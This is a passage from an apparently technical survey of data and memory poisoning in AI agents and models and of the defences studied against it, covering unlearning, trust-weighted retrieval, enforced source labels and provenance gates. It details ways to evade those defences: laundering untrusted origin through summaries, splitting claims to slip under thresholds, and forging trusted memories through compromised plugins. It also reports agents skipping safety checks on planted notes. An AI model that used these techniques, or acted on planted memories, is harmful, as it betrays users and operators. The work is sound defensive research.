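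Suppose a developer releases a new version every five hours and discovers a harmful behavior after 30 days. By testing old versions and halving the range each time, they can search the 144 versions in about eight rounds. This finds the first version in which the behavior was measurable, but the poisoning may have begun well before that. Provenance records can help find when it began. If the earliest suspicious account was active ten days before the first measurable effect, the developer should go back at least ten days further.

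Storage should not prevent a company of Cursor's size from keeping old versions. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the training infrastructure, said the full model is about one terabyte, so keeping every version for 30 days would take 144 terabytes. The engineers found that few weights change in one training step, so they send only the changes from one data center to another, which can make the transfer about 20 times smaller. A developer could store old checkpoints the same way, although the savings would be smaller if more weights changed between releases.

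The bigger problem with returning to a month-old checkpoint is losing what the model has learned since. Retraining on that month's honest data may not recover it, because in a loop like Cursor's, each version produced the sessions used to train the next, so honest users were reacting to a model that was already poisoned. If a user gave a thumbs-up to a convincing false answer, that rating remains in the data even after the developer deletes everything the attacker submitted. The sessions also came from different versions than the restored model, and Cursor has found such mismatched data harder to train on. The developer may have to discard most of the month's feedback and collect more.

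### Finding the data responsible

If the developer can identify the poisoned data, they can keep more of the rest. Influence estimates are one way to look for it. Suppose b is a known bad output and z is a training example. If L is the training loss, which is low for outputs that the model considers likely, then one training step of size η on z changes the loss on b by approximately

−η ∇L(b) · ∇L(z).

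If the two gradients, marked ∇, point in similar directions, training on z lowers the loss on b and makes the bad output more likely, so z is a possible cause. Full influence functions also account for how the rest of the training data would have changed the result. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to find and unlearn poisoned data.

This requires a known bad output to start from, as did the attribution methods that Weckbecker and colleagues tested on learned preferences. The search is harder when the poisoning is spread across many items. If 1,000 items each contributed a thousandth of the effect, their individual scores may be too small to distinguish from the errors in the estimates for millions of clean items. Adding up the scores by account, source or week could reveal a pattern, if the developer recorded this information when collecting the data.

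If developers trace only some of the poisoned data, the rest can restore its effect. Retraining without the bad data, which developers usually treat as the ideal remedy, is ideal only if they have found all of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and colleagues, 2024), the researchers manipulated 1% of a training set. Retraining failed to remove the harm even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated samples. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and an attacker has supplied 1,250, a developer who finds 80% of them still leaves 250.

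An alternative is to edit the weights directly, using the known poison as a sample of the rest. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) estimates each weight's importance to the known poison (F) and to the training data as a whole (D). If F is more than α times D, SSD multiplies the weight by λD/F, or leaves it unchanged if that number is above 1. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the poison as to the whole data shrinks to a twentieth of its value. The undiscovered poison has little effect on D because it makes up only a tiny part of the data, and the model can't relearn the backdoor from it because SSD involves no further training.

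*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved this method and tested it on image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned. The developer had found anywhere from one poisoned sample to all of them. On average across these cases, full retraining repaired 40.68% of the poison's effect, the original SSD repaired 83.41% and the new version repaired 93.72%. The new version also reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

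These results are impressive for a method that needs little compute, but the main tests used a conspicuous backdoor, a pattern of white pixels that made the classifier choose the wrong category. The response to such a trigger may depend on a small set of weights. A gradual shift in which libraries a language model recommends could involve many weights that the model also needs for honest recommendations, in which case SSD might do more damage or remove less of the poison.

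### Does machine unlearning remove poison?

SSD is a method of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of certain training data without retraining from scratch. Much of this research concerns privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data, so the company knows exactly what to remove.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under similarly favorable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The tests used an image classifier and a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that had been trained to judge film reviews. None of the methods consistently matched retraining without the poisoned samples.

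The results depended strongly on the kind of attack. In one test, poison in 2.5% of the images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.62%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.69%, not far below a retrained model's 89.24%. But the same treatment typically failed against poison aimed at particular images, even when general accuracy stayed competitive with a retrained model's, so a developer who checked only general accuracy could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

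Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. Poisoned samples move the weights further than random clean samples do, so removing their effect takes more training. Poisoned samples also move the weights in directions that clean data barely affect, so further training on clean data hardly reverses the change. The second explanation resembles the reason that gradient clipping is weak against colluding users.

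The researchers also devised a better way to check whether unlearning has worked. They added faint random noise to some training samples, using a different pattern for each, and recorded the patterns. After unlearning, they measured how strongly the model's gradients still correlated with the recorded noise. If no trace of those samples remained, the correlation would average zero. Most of the methods passed a standard test for whether a sample was in the training data, but the noise test showed that traces remained. A developer could add this kind of harmless noise to training data to test an unlearning method before an attack, although a method that removes traces of random noise might still fail against deliberate poison.

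Newer results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of poisoning and the setting, even when all of the poison had been identified. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need the original training data. It uses a small set of examples that resemble the suspected poison to find the corresponding change in the weights, then subtracts that change. This almost eliminated backdoors with little damage to the model's other abilities. The method requires the developer to know what kind of poison to imitate, which is easier for a visible trigger than for a slow change in opinions or recommendations. *Position* (2026) cites Pawelczyk and colleagues' results in arguing that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

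Unlearning can also strengthen a backdoor. The attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) plants a weak backdoor that does not show up in the usual measurements. When the developer later makes the model unlearn some clean data, the backdoor's attack success rate rises, in some cases to more than double. Someone who can both contribute data and request its deletion could therefore use a privacy feature as part of the attack. Developers should test a model after unlearning as carefully as after training.

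Developers would also have to repeat those tests for a model that keeps learning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that supposedly forgotten information can return after a little further training on related but harmless data. If a developer unlearns a poisoned recommendation on Monday and updates the model every five hours, training on ordinary user data could bring it back by the end of the week. But the developer now knows which behavior to look for and can test every later release for it.

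## Content screening and source-weighted ranking in the Aegis memory store

A developer can test new weights before releasing them, but an agent's memory changes each time the software saves a note. Gates for memory therefore usually check single notes, either when the software writes them or when it retrieves them. Karunanidhi (*Utility Under Attack*, 2026) tested one gate of each kind in Aegis, an open-source memory store for AI agents. Karunanidhi works at Quantify Labs, which develops Aegis, but reports poor results for both gates.

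### The two gates

The first gate screens the content of each note in up to four stages before Aegis stores it. Stage one checks the format, such as length and encoding. Stage two looks for secrets such as passwords and card numbers. Stage three uses fixed rules to detect prompt injection. Stage four asks a language model whether the note is an injection, but only if the note comes from an untrusted or unknown source, will be visible to other agents, or was flagged in stage three.

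By default, stage four is off and Aegis flags a suspected injection instead of rejecting it, according to the project's documentation, Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*.

The second gate is a ranking. Aegis gives each memory a trust level based on the channel it came through. The user's own messages count as internal, while web pages, tool outputs and notes from other agents count as untrusted. The level says nothing about whether a memory is true. When the agent needs information, Aegis measures how similar each memory is in meaning to the question and ranks the memories by

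score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms for age, past usefulness and the like.

Similarity is at most 1. Trust is 0 for untrusted memories and 0.7 for internal ones. The weights w_s and w_t determine how much similarity and trust count.

### 360 false statements

Karunanidhi tested Aegis on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Each question comes with about 50 earlier sessions, and the answer is somewhere in them. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate memory, roughly 250 per question, and retrieved the 15 highest-ranked ones. A language model had to answer from those 15 alone, or abstain if they didn't contain the answer. On a sample of 120 questions, its accuracy was 0.850.

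Karunanidhi used another language model to poison the store. For each question, the model was given the true answer, made up a plausible false one, and wrote three short exchanges that stated it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false exchanges said 15. The exchanges reused the key words of the question but contained no instructions or hidden triggers, and Karunanidhi did not try to optimize them. The resulting 360 memories made up 1.2% of the store, and all were labeled untrusted.

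Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, and the screen refused none of the 360. A poisoned memory ranked first for every question. Poison made up 20% of the retrieved text, so all three false exchanges were among the 15 memories retrieved every time.

The figure of 1.2% understates the attack, because the attacker knew every question in advance and aimed three memories at each. Karunanidhi considers this realistic for an assistant with a known purpose. That seems fair for an agent that pays invoices, since anyone can guess that it will look up bank details, but less fair for questions about a stranger's playlists. In other ways, the test was easier to withstand than a real attack could be. For example, a real attacker could try many phrasings and keep the ones that rank best.

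### Falsity is not visible in the text

The screen works much better on the attacks it was built for. With stage four on, it caught 83.2% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious-looking words. Without stage four, it caught 62% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with the 1.5%, although they come from different settings. Two other detectors wrongly flagged 42.8% of the same harmless sentences.

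The injection rules produced none of the detections in the 62%. All of them came from stage two, which reacted to strings that looked like passwords. The same kind of check rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges when Karunanidhi loaded the full benchmark.

An injection has to contain an instruction to the model, and a detector can look for that. The false statement about playlists has the same form as a true one, so a screen would need to have the right number already. Karunanidhi concludes that a better content-only detector wouldn't help. *SMSR* (2026) proves a related result for retrieval. Under an assumption about how similarity works, no deterministic filter that checks only content is guaranteed to stop an attacker who has unlimited attempts to adapt.

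*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in other detectors. Its benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attempts to plant something in an agent's memory. Some have recognizable signs, such as a command to remember something, while others look like ordinary facts or records of past tasks. The best of four existing prompt-injection defenses caught 84.44% of the recognizable attempts and 42.50% of the ordinary-looking ones. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered the first figure to 74.45% and left the second almost unchanged. Retraining a smaller detector raised its detection rate on the ordinary-looking attempts from 18.34% to 46.66%.

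Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) report a newer, more encouraging result in *HEAMS*. They placed 360 MPBench attacks in their own memory store and had a language model look for poison in general. Without screening, 40% of the attacks failed to influence the agent's answer. That share rose to 85% when the model screened notes before storage, to 82.22% when it screened them at retrieval, and to about 89% when it did both.

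This is consistent with Karunanidhi's result, because many MPBench attacks aim for actions such as skipping a login check or fetching a file from an unfamiliar address. A language model can recognize these as risky from general knowledge, even if they read like office policy, but it can't use general knowledge to check how many playlists someone has. So Karunanidhi's conclusion holds for private or obscure facts but is probably too pessimistic about lies that would be dangerous to act on.

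An attack's success also depends on how readily the agent saves information, though an agent that saves less also remembers less. When Dash and colleagues planted plainly stated false facts, the agent OpenClaw saved 8.33% of them, and 5.93% of those saved affected a later session. Hermes saved 64.50%, and 42.12% of those affected a later session. The whole attack therefore worked about 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw and about 27% on Hermes, a far bigger difference than any between the detectors.

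### What the trust weight can overcome

If the screen lets a false statement in, the ranking has to keep it away from the agent. An internal memory gets a bonus of 0.7 × w_t over an untrusted one. The untrusted memory ranks higher anyway if its lead in similarity, multiplied by w_s, exceeds this bonus. Leaving out the smaller terms, the lead it needs is

0.7 × w_t / w_s.

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so the poison's lead over the genuine evidence only had to exceed 0.175. The lead was 0.32 because the attacker had phrased the poison like the question.

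Suppose the true memory has a similarity of 0.50 and the false one 0.82. The true memory scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405, while the false one scores 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492, so it ranks higher. Accuracy was 0.317 with the shipped weights and 0.300 with the trust term off, a difference that chance could easily explain. Karunanidhi had chosen the weight by intuition and did this arithmetic only afterward.

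Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 increases the required lead to 0.544. The true memory in the example then scores 0.470 and the false one 0.369. Accuracy under attack rose to 0.475, and a poisoned memory ranked first for 2% of questions.

In this test, though, every untrusted memory was poison, so the label alone identified the poison. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the store. In one, 18.7% of the memories were harmless but untrusted, so about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. The other had no poison, but the memories containing the true answers were labeled untrusted.

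| Contents of the store | Accuracy, trust term off | Accuracy, raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poison is the only untrusted material | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| Poison, plus much harmless untrusted material | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| No poison, but the true evidence is untrusted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The 0.7000 result makes source-weighted ranking look better than it is. None of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower removed irrelevant memories as well as poisoned ones. In the last version, the raised weight kept the evidence out of the 15 retrieved memories for all 120 questions. The model nearly always abstained instead of making up an answer, so the failure was at least visible.

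The raised weight is harsh on untrusted memories because similarity can't exceed 1. To outrank an internal memory, an untrusted one needs a similarity more than 0.544 higher, which is impossible if the internal memory's similarity is above about 0.46. If 15 internal memories are that similar to the question, no untrusted memory can be retrieved. This didn't always happen in the first test, where poison still filled 8.8% of the retrieved text. But a store of 250 exchanges about one person's life will often hold enough loosely related internal memories to fill every place.

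Whether to raise the trust weight depends on where the agent's useful information comes from. The raised weight gained 17.5 to 38 percentage points on attacked questions but lost about 82 points on questions with untrusted evidence. One question with untrusted evidence therefore cancels the gain on roughly two to five attacked questions. An agent that compares suppliers on the web gets most of its useful facts from untrusted sources, so for that agent the raised weight would be far worse than no trust term unless attacks were very common.

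Karunanidhi argues that no setting in between would work either, because an attacker can gain a lead about as large as the normal spread of similarities in the store. That is plausible, but the study measured only two settings, with one memory store, one similarity model and one answering model.

### A limited number of places

Karunanidhi proposes instead to limit how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted. With 15 places, Aegis might reserve 12 for internal memories and leave three for untrusted ones. Poisoned memories could then take at most three places, however similar they are to the question, and useful outside information could still get in. Karunanidhi has neither built nor tested this.

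Judging by the first test, the limit would have to be very low. When Aegis had no defense, the poison took exactly three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have kept none of it out. A limit of one would have removed two of the three false statements. But if the true answer also came from outside, it would have to compete with the poison for that single place, and the poison resembles the question more closely. A quota therefore protects evidence from trusted sources well, but gives much less protection to true information from the web, which shares its few places with everything else from the web.

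### Trust scores that a model assigns

Aegis bases trust on the source, whereas Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried basing it partly on a language model's judgment of each entry. Their agent answers questions about health records, and the attacker tries to make it confuse one patient with another. Each candidate entry gets a score between 0 and 1 that combines the model's judgment with checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. The score declines as the entry ages, and the agent ignores entries that score below a threshold.

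The results depended almost entirely on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the defense rejected all 23 candidate memories, so the store stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned. It gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0, so filtering at retrieval would have removed none of them. The poisoned entries contained explicit instructions to swap patients, which should be easier to spot than a plain false statement.

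Lowering a memory's score over time doesn't correct a wrong initial score. If a true memory and a false one both start at 1.0 on the same day, their scores stay equal, and a rule that drops one also drops the other. For example, a genuine note about a user's penicillin allergy would expire on the same schedule as a planted one.

Sunil and colleagues also found that genuine memories can crowd out poisoned ones. With GPT-4o-mini and an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. Adding six genuine memories, two of them about the targeted patient, cut this to 6.67%. The roughly 250 genuine memories per question in the Aegis test gave no such protection, probably because the poisoned memories there matched the question more closely than the genuine ones did.

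### The cost when nobody attacks

Most agents handle far more honest traffic than hostile traffic, so a defense's small drawbacks in everyday use can add up. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these drawbacks for four simple defenses, using 255 questions about five long conversations that contained no attacks. Each setup was run three times.

Two of the defenses, a filter for known injection phrases and a filter for material that didn't come from the user, never blocked anything. The second had nothing to block because the conversations contained no outside material, so the study can't show how it would affect an agent that reads the web. A language model that checked each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250. In another check, the model judged every retrieved memory and dropped those it judged untrustworthy. It dropped only 2.2% of retrieved memories, but 14.9% of questions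 lost at least one.

An audit of 50 of these drops found a good reason for only two. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, and three of those turned a right answer into a wrong one. Bhowmik suspects that the model made so many mistakes because it saw each memory as a short fragment, without the question or the original message.

None of the defenses caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Running all four increased the agent's token use by 4.5%. This small increase suggests that operators have little reason to avoid light screening. The same isn't true of a gate as strict as Aegis's raised trust weight, which eliminated nearly all the accuracy when the evidence came from outside.

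### Why attack success rate misleads

Researchers usually judge these defenses by the attack success rate. By that measure, the health-records agent with GPT-4o-mini did perfectly at the storage stage because no poison got into its memory, but nothing else got in either. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a success rate of zero for a memory that takes an entry's origin into account, whether the attacker supplied two poisoned entries or fifteen, because every injected entry scored below a trust threshold. Aegis's raised weight also kept material out based on its source, and only the test with untrusted evidence showed the harm this could do.

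Karunanidhi instead measures how much of the memory's usefulness remains by dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on the clean store. Aegis retained 35% of its usefulness without a trust term and 56% when the term had the raised weight. This measure also includes harm the attacker didn't aim for. In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), agents that had read one poisoned item still completed most of their tasks, but in three of the five memory systems they became worse at recalling honest conversations.

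Like the broad tests of new model versions, this average can hide a narrow attack, such as a change to one supplier's bank details. Operators therefore also need the attack success rate.

### Ordinary sentences over several months

Karunanidhi added the poison all at once, but neither gate would have done better if he had added it gradually. The screen checks each note separately, and a note's similarity to a question doesn't depend on when it was written. An attacker could place one false sentence on each of three websites over three months and end up with the same three memories.

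Decay would add little work for the attacker. With Velida's 69-day expiry, writing one new sentence every 23 days would keep three in the store. Any limit on the rate of writing strict enough to stop that would also stop normal use.

The raised trust weight is the only setting here that slow poisoning doesn't weaken, because it penalizes an untrusted memory equally whether the attacker sends one a day or one a year. But it depends on the memory's source label staying correct. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to launder an untrusted origin: through the agent's own summaries, through a trusted tool that repeats the claim, and through false corroboration. A slow attack allows more time for one of these to happen, and once it does, the false statement gets the same bonus as the user's own words and outranks accurate information from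 the web. Other designs, such as those that *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compares, use the label to restrict what a memory can cause the agent to do.

Aegis can also report memories that contradict each other, according to Quantify Labs. Karunanidhi didn't test this feature, but it may work better against the playlist attack than either gate, since the store contains both 20 and 15. Someone would still have to decide which number is right. For playlists, the agent could check Spotify each time and ignore its memory, but it has no similar source for checking what a user said they preferred last spring.

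## Source labels enforced outside the model in an office assistant

Aegis used source labels only to rank memories, while other designs use them to restrict actions. The model can look up a bank account that came from an email, for example, but the runtime won't send money there until the user agrees. (The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that stores memories and carries out actions.)

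*Ask, Forget, Repair*, published in November 2026 by the independent researcher Radhika Motwani, measured how well this works and its drawbacks. The experiment simulated a back-office assistant that handled payments and reports for twenty invented companies over 60 sessions, with each of six language models as the agent. In each run, the user stated 20 details directly. Another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, which also contained 30 planted items. Each model had five runs, for a total of 150 planted items per model.

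A third of the planted items contradicted something the user had said, and a third supplied a detail the user had never given. The rest were standing instructions, such as one to copy material to an outside address. Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user made a request that depended on the same subject.

### One supplier's bank account

Suppose the user has never mentioned a bank account for a supplier called Harbor Paper, but an email in session 12 gives one. In session 30, the user asks the agent to pay Harbor Paper's invoice.

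With no defense, the model saves the bank account as a short note without a source. In session 30, the runtime retrieves the note, the model selects it, and the payment goes to that account, whether the email came from the supplier or from a thief.

With labels alone, the runtime marks the note as untrusted, attaches the email's identifier and sets the note to expire after 20 sessions. The model receives the label in session 30, but nothing prevents it from paying anyway.

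With enforcement, the runtime also controls the payment. If the model proposes the account from the email, the runtime shows the user the account and its source, and pays only if the user approves. It then stores the account as the user's statement, so the next payment needs no prompt. If the model asks the user for the account instead, the runtime stores the answer in the same way.

Under enforcement, an untrusted memory also can't start an action by itself, and a value from the user takes priority over any other. If the user had given Harbor Paper's account in session 3, a thief's email in session 12 would not have changed the account used for payment. But a genuine email about a change of bank apparently would not have changed it either, so the payment would have gone to the old account. The simulation did not measure this drawback because no facts changed in it.

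### Labels that a model can ignore

The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns come from separate runs without planted items and show how often the agent completed a request correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, labels | Attack success, enforced | Correct alone, no defense | Correct alone, labels | Correct alone, enforced |
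|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Without a defense, most of the spread between models came from differences in what they saved. Llama saved something from all 108 distinct planted documents. The other five models together saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded ones, such as those telling the agent to ignore an earlier setting. When the document only stated the false detail, they saved it much more often, in up to 37 of 50 cases.

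Labels alone nearly eliminated the attacks on four models, but 15% still succeeded against Terra and 67% against Llama. When only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used one for a payment or other real action in 566 cases. Luna did so in 19 of 196 cases, Terra in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. When a trusted memory was also in view, models that used a memory chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. An attacker is therefore most likely to succeed on subjects the user has said nothing about.

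Luna and Terra both come from OpenAI, so a developer can't tell from the vendor whether a model will follow labels, and an update could change whether it does. This is a strong reason to enforce the labels in software, even if the current model seems to follow them.

With enforcement, attacks succeeded only against Llama, and only when the simulated user approved a prompt. The simulated user approved a planted value one time in ten. When Motwani raised that rate to one in two, attack success reached 15.3% for Llama, 4% for Terra and 0.7% for Luna. It stayed at zero for the other three models, which never proposed an untrusted value for a real action.

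The figure for Llama would probably be much higher against an attacker who knew the rules. Standing instructions can't start an action, and the user's own statement overrides any item that contradicts it, so only items that fill a gap should reach an approval prompt. These were a third of the total, so if the user approves half of them, about 17% of all planted items should succeed, close to the measured 15.3%. An attacker who planted only gap-filling items might therefore succeed nearly half the time.

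The planted texts were fixed templates that nobody adapted to the defense. The results without enforcement are therefore lower bounds. Better wording shouldn't defeat the runtime's rules directly, because they don't depend on wording, but it might persuade more people to approve a bad prompt. No real people took part in the experiment.

### What enforcement costs

Under enforcement, each of the six models completed 86% of requests correctly on its own. The figure is the same for all of them because it depends on the workload. Each of the 15 genuine outside details required one exchange with the user the first time a real action depended on it, and those 15 first uses account for the other 14% of the 105 requests.

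The number of requests that need the user therefore grows with the number of different outside facts, and hardly at all with the total number of requests. If the same 15 facts had served 1,050 requests, only 1.4% would have needed the user. An assistant that deals with new suppliers every day would need the user far more often.

Llama's exchanges were confirmation prompts, about 10 per 100 requests. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user for the detail instead. A prompt is less work for the user because it already shows the account and its source. An open question may be safer because the user has to find the account. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but Motwani points out that a real user might copy the account from the same malicious email, and the runtime would then store the thief's account as the user's own statement.

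### Merging, expiry and retraction

Labels without enforcement hindered the careful models more than enforcement did. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests on their own, because the runtime merged notes on the same subject every five sessions. A merged note took the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date among its parts. When a user's answer was merged with an old email, the answer became untrusted, and the model asked the user for it again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about details the user had already given.

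Giving a merged note the highest trust level of any of its parts would be worse, because an attacker's text would gain the user's authority. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted notes. Across all models and runs, the user supplied a detail 354 times and never had to repeat one.

Merging also lets an attacker do harm without getting a false value accepted. When a planted note about a supplier is merged with the user's own instructions about that supplier, those instructions can become untrusted and expire. Under attack, the detail Sonnet needed was missing for 12% of requests with labels alone and 2% with enforcement.

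Expiry also removed some genuine notes from outside. For Sonnet, Gemini and Llama, no details were missing without a defense, and 1% to 4% were missing under enforcement. Approval preserves a useful fact because the user's statements do not expire.

At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had carried a planted item. With labels, this removed all the planted notes. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted notes the agent had saved remained, because they contained no source to search for. Motwani didn't count how many genuine memories the retractions also removed.

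### How a web page becomes the user's habit

The labels carried over to the agent's notes because the runtime marked everything the model wrote in a session after reading an outside document. Motwani also tried letting only verbatim tool output expire, but this changed nothing because the attacker's claims remained in the agent's own notes.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of laundering through such notes. A web page tells the agent to resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup. While condensing its notes, the agent stores this as "user workflow memory". When the user asks for help setting up a monitor in a later session, the agent retrieves what looks like the user's established habit. The note contains no suspicious command, and its only false part is the claim that the workflow is the user's.

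In tests with banking, travel and office tools, 96% to 100% of the summaries presented outside content as the user's history or an approved procedure, depending on the model that wrote them. With one small model, 99% of the summaries did so, although only 8.3% of the attacks led to the harmful action. A store can therefore be full of falsely trusted notes even when few attacks succeed, and another model might act on those notes, or the same model might when handling another request.

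Xu and colleagues found that two simple remedies failed. Searching finished summaries for signs of their source didn't reduce attack success at all, because the summaries had already lost that information. Instructing the model to mention the source in the text left attack success at 97% and 100% for two small models. Their own design keeps the source in a separate field that the model can't change. Each claim in a memory then gets no more authority than its least trusted source:

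authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of source 1, …, authority of source n).

Making payments, sending messages and changing passwords require a memory that the user has confirmed, but searching and reading do not. When the labels were intact, the gate blocked every unauthorized high-risk action, and in the main tests it allowed every confirmed one. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

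Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, examined the code of OpenClaw, a real agent that lacks such a gate. OpenClaw surrounds outside text with markers and adds a warning for the model, but nothing checks the markers before the agent acts. In one of their scenarios, an email recommends a "daily health-check" and includes the attacker's web address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker. A gate that checks only who made the request would allow this, because the request came from the owner. The gate also has to check where the address came from. Maloyan and Namiot specify such a gate but have not yet measured how well it stops attacks.

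### Authority fixed when the memory is written

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck argues that a defense is unsafe if it decides from anything an attacker can transform. Let D(x) be the authority that a defense gives to memory x. The defense is malleable if some available transformation τ makes

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

without a trusted party's consent. Louck's three ways of laundering (summaries, trusted tools and false corroboration) are all such transformations.

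A defense that judges content is malleable because a paraphrase changes the content. A defense that follows derivation history is also malleable if a paraphrase can break a note's link to the web page it came from and the system trusts notes without links. In Louck's tests, distrusting such notes cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but still let through 74% of attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the claim. It also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

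Louck's runtime sets a memory's authority when the memory is written, based on the channel the information came through. Anything made from untrusted inputs stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received them. An untrusted value can support a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorizes that particular payment. Across eight models, no laundering attack succeeded against this design, while 68% succeeded against content scoring and 47% against derivation tracking. Every corroborated legitimate action still went through.

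A computer also checked the rule by examining all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. No untrusted memory caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. The argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand.

The proof assumes that the runtime labels every channel correctly, that nobody has taken over a trusted channel or the user's channel, and that the corroborating sources are independent. It also treats a paraphrase as changing a memory's text and links but not its origin field. A real agent writes a new note, so the runtime must track which inputs the note came from. Louck's design therefore needs derivation history too, but it records every input, whereas the weaker designs estimate which inputs mattered. Louck leaves open the case where a model assembles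 a payment address from several fragments in its input, because the runtime may not be able to determine where the finished address came from.

### Finer tracking and the ways around it

Estimating which inputs mattered is attractive because a label that covers everything in the context blocks many legitimate actions. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested 13 legitimate actions whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A coarse rule blocked all of them. When the gate checked each part of an action separately, such as a payment's recipient and amount, nine could go ahead and none used the attacker's values. For example, if a trusted bill contained the right account, the gate could replace the attacker's account with it.

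Ouyang and Hou also propose weighted links between memories. When the agent writes a note, a second language model can give each earlier memory a weight from 0 to 1, estimating how much it influenced the note. The note takes the label of the least trusted memory whose weight is above a threshold. If no weight is above the threshold, the note counts as trusted.

An untrusted label can wear away under this rule. Suppose the first summary of a web page has a link of 0.9, and each further summary has a link 70% as strong as the previous one. The weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary becomes trusted even though every word of it may go back to the web page. (These are weights that Ouyang and Hou chose to explore the problem, not measurements of a real agent.)

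Spreading a message over several sources could have the same effect. If five untrusted web pages each supply a fifth of a claim and the judge gives each a weight of 0.2, none exceeds the threshold, so the combined note would count as trusted. Ouyang and Hou tested a related case, with one untrusted source at 0.2 alongside stronger trusted ones, and the forbidden action went through.

One stricter setting counts any link above zero, and another blocks sensitive actions based on memories without recorded sources. Together they stopped the attacks tested, but the second also blocked one of four kinds of harmless workflow, in which the user had directly told the agent to send an email later. For payments, this seems an acceptable drawback, since the user can confirm the action again.

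### Valid labels on false statements

Source labels can't help if an attacker takes over something the system trusts, such as a plugin with permission to write to memory. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested notes claiming that the agent had already done a safety check, such as validating a medical record's source. With GPT-4o and reworded notes, the agent skipped the check in 99% of attacks, even when the system required a valid signature on every memory. The compromised plugin was authorized to write to memory, so its signatures were valid.

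The same reworded notes succeeded only 44% of the time against a smaller Llama model, probably because it often missed what they implied. A stronger model may therefore be more vulnerable to this attack.

Rahman and Kim keep a separate log of the safety steps that the agent has performed. Only the trusted code that performs a step can write to the log. Before the agent skips a check, the runtime looks for a matching entry about the same subject and runs the check if it finds none. This stopped every attack on three models and never blocked a legitimate skip.

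The log protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. Its entries also never expire, so a patient attacker can exploit an old one. If a supplier passes a genuine check in January and someone changes its records in June, the January entry still lets the agent skip the check. Expiry dates or fresh checks would prevent this. The log also shows only that the agent ran whatever check the developer had written, not that a bank account belongs to a supplier.

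Louck's requirement for two trusted sources gives some protection against a compromised one. In tests where an attacker controlled one source and used it to confirm an untrusted value, every attack failed. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring three confirmations brought that back to zero. But the requirement applies only when the value came from an untrusted memory. If the compromised source itself writes the false account into memory, the runtime labels it trusted and requires no confirmation.

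### What an attacker gains by waiting

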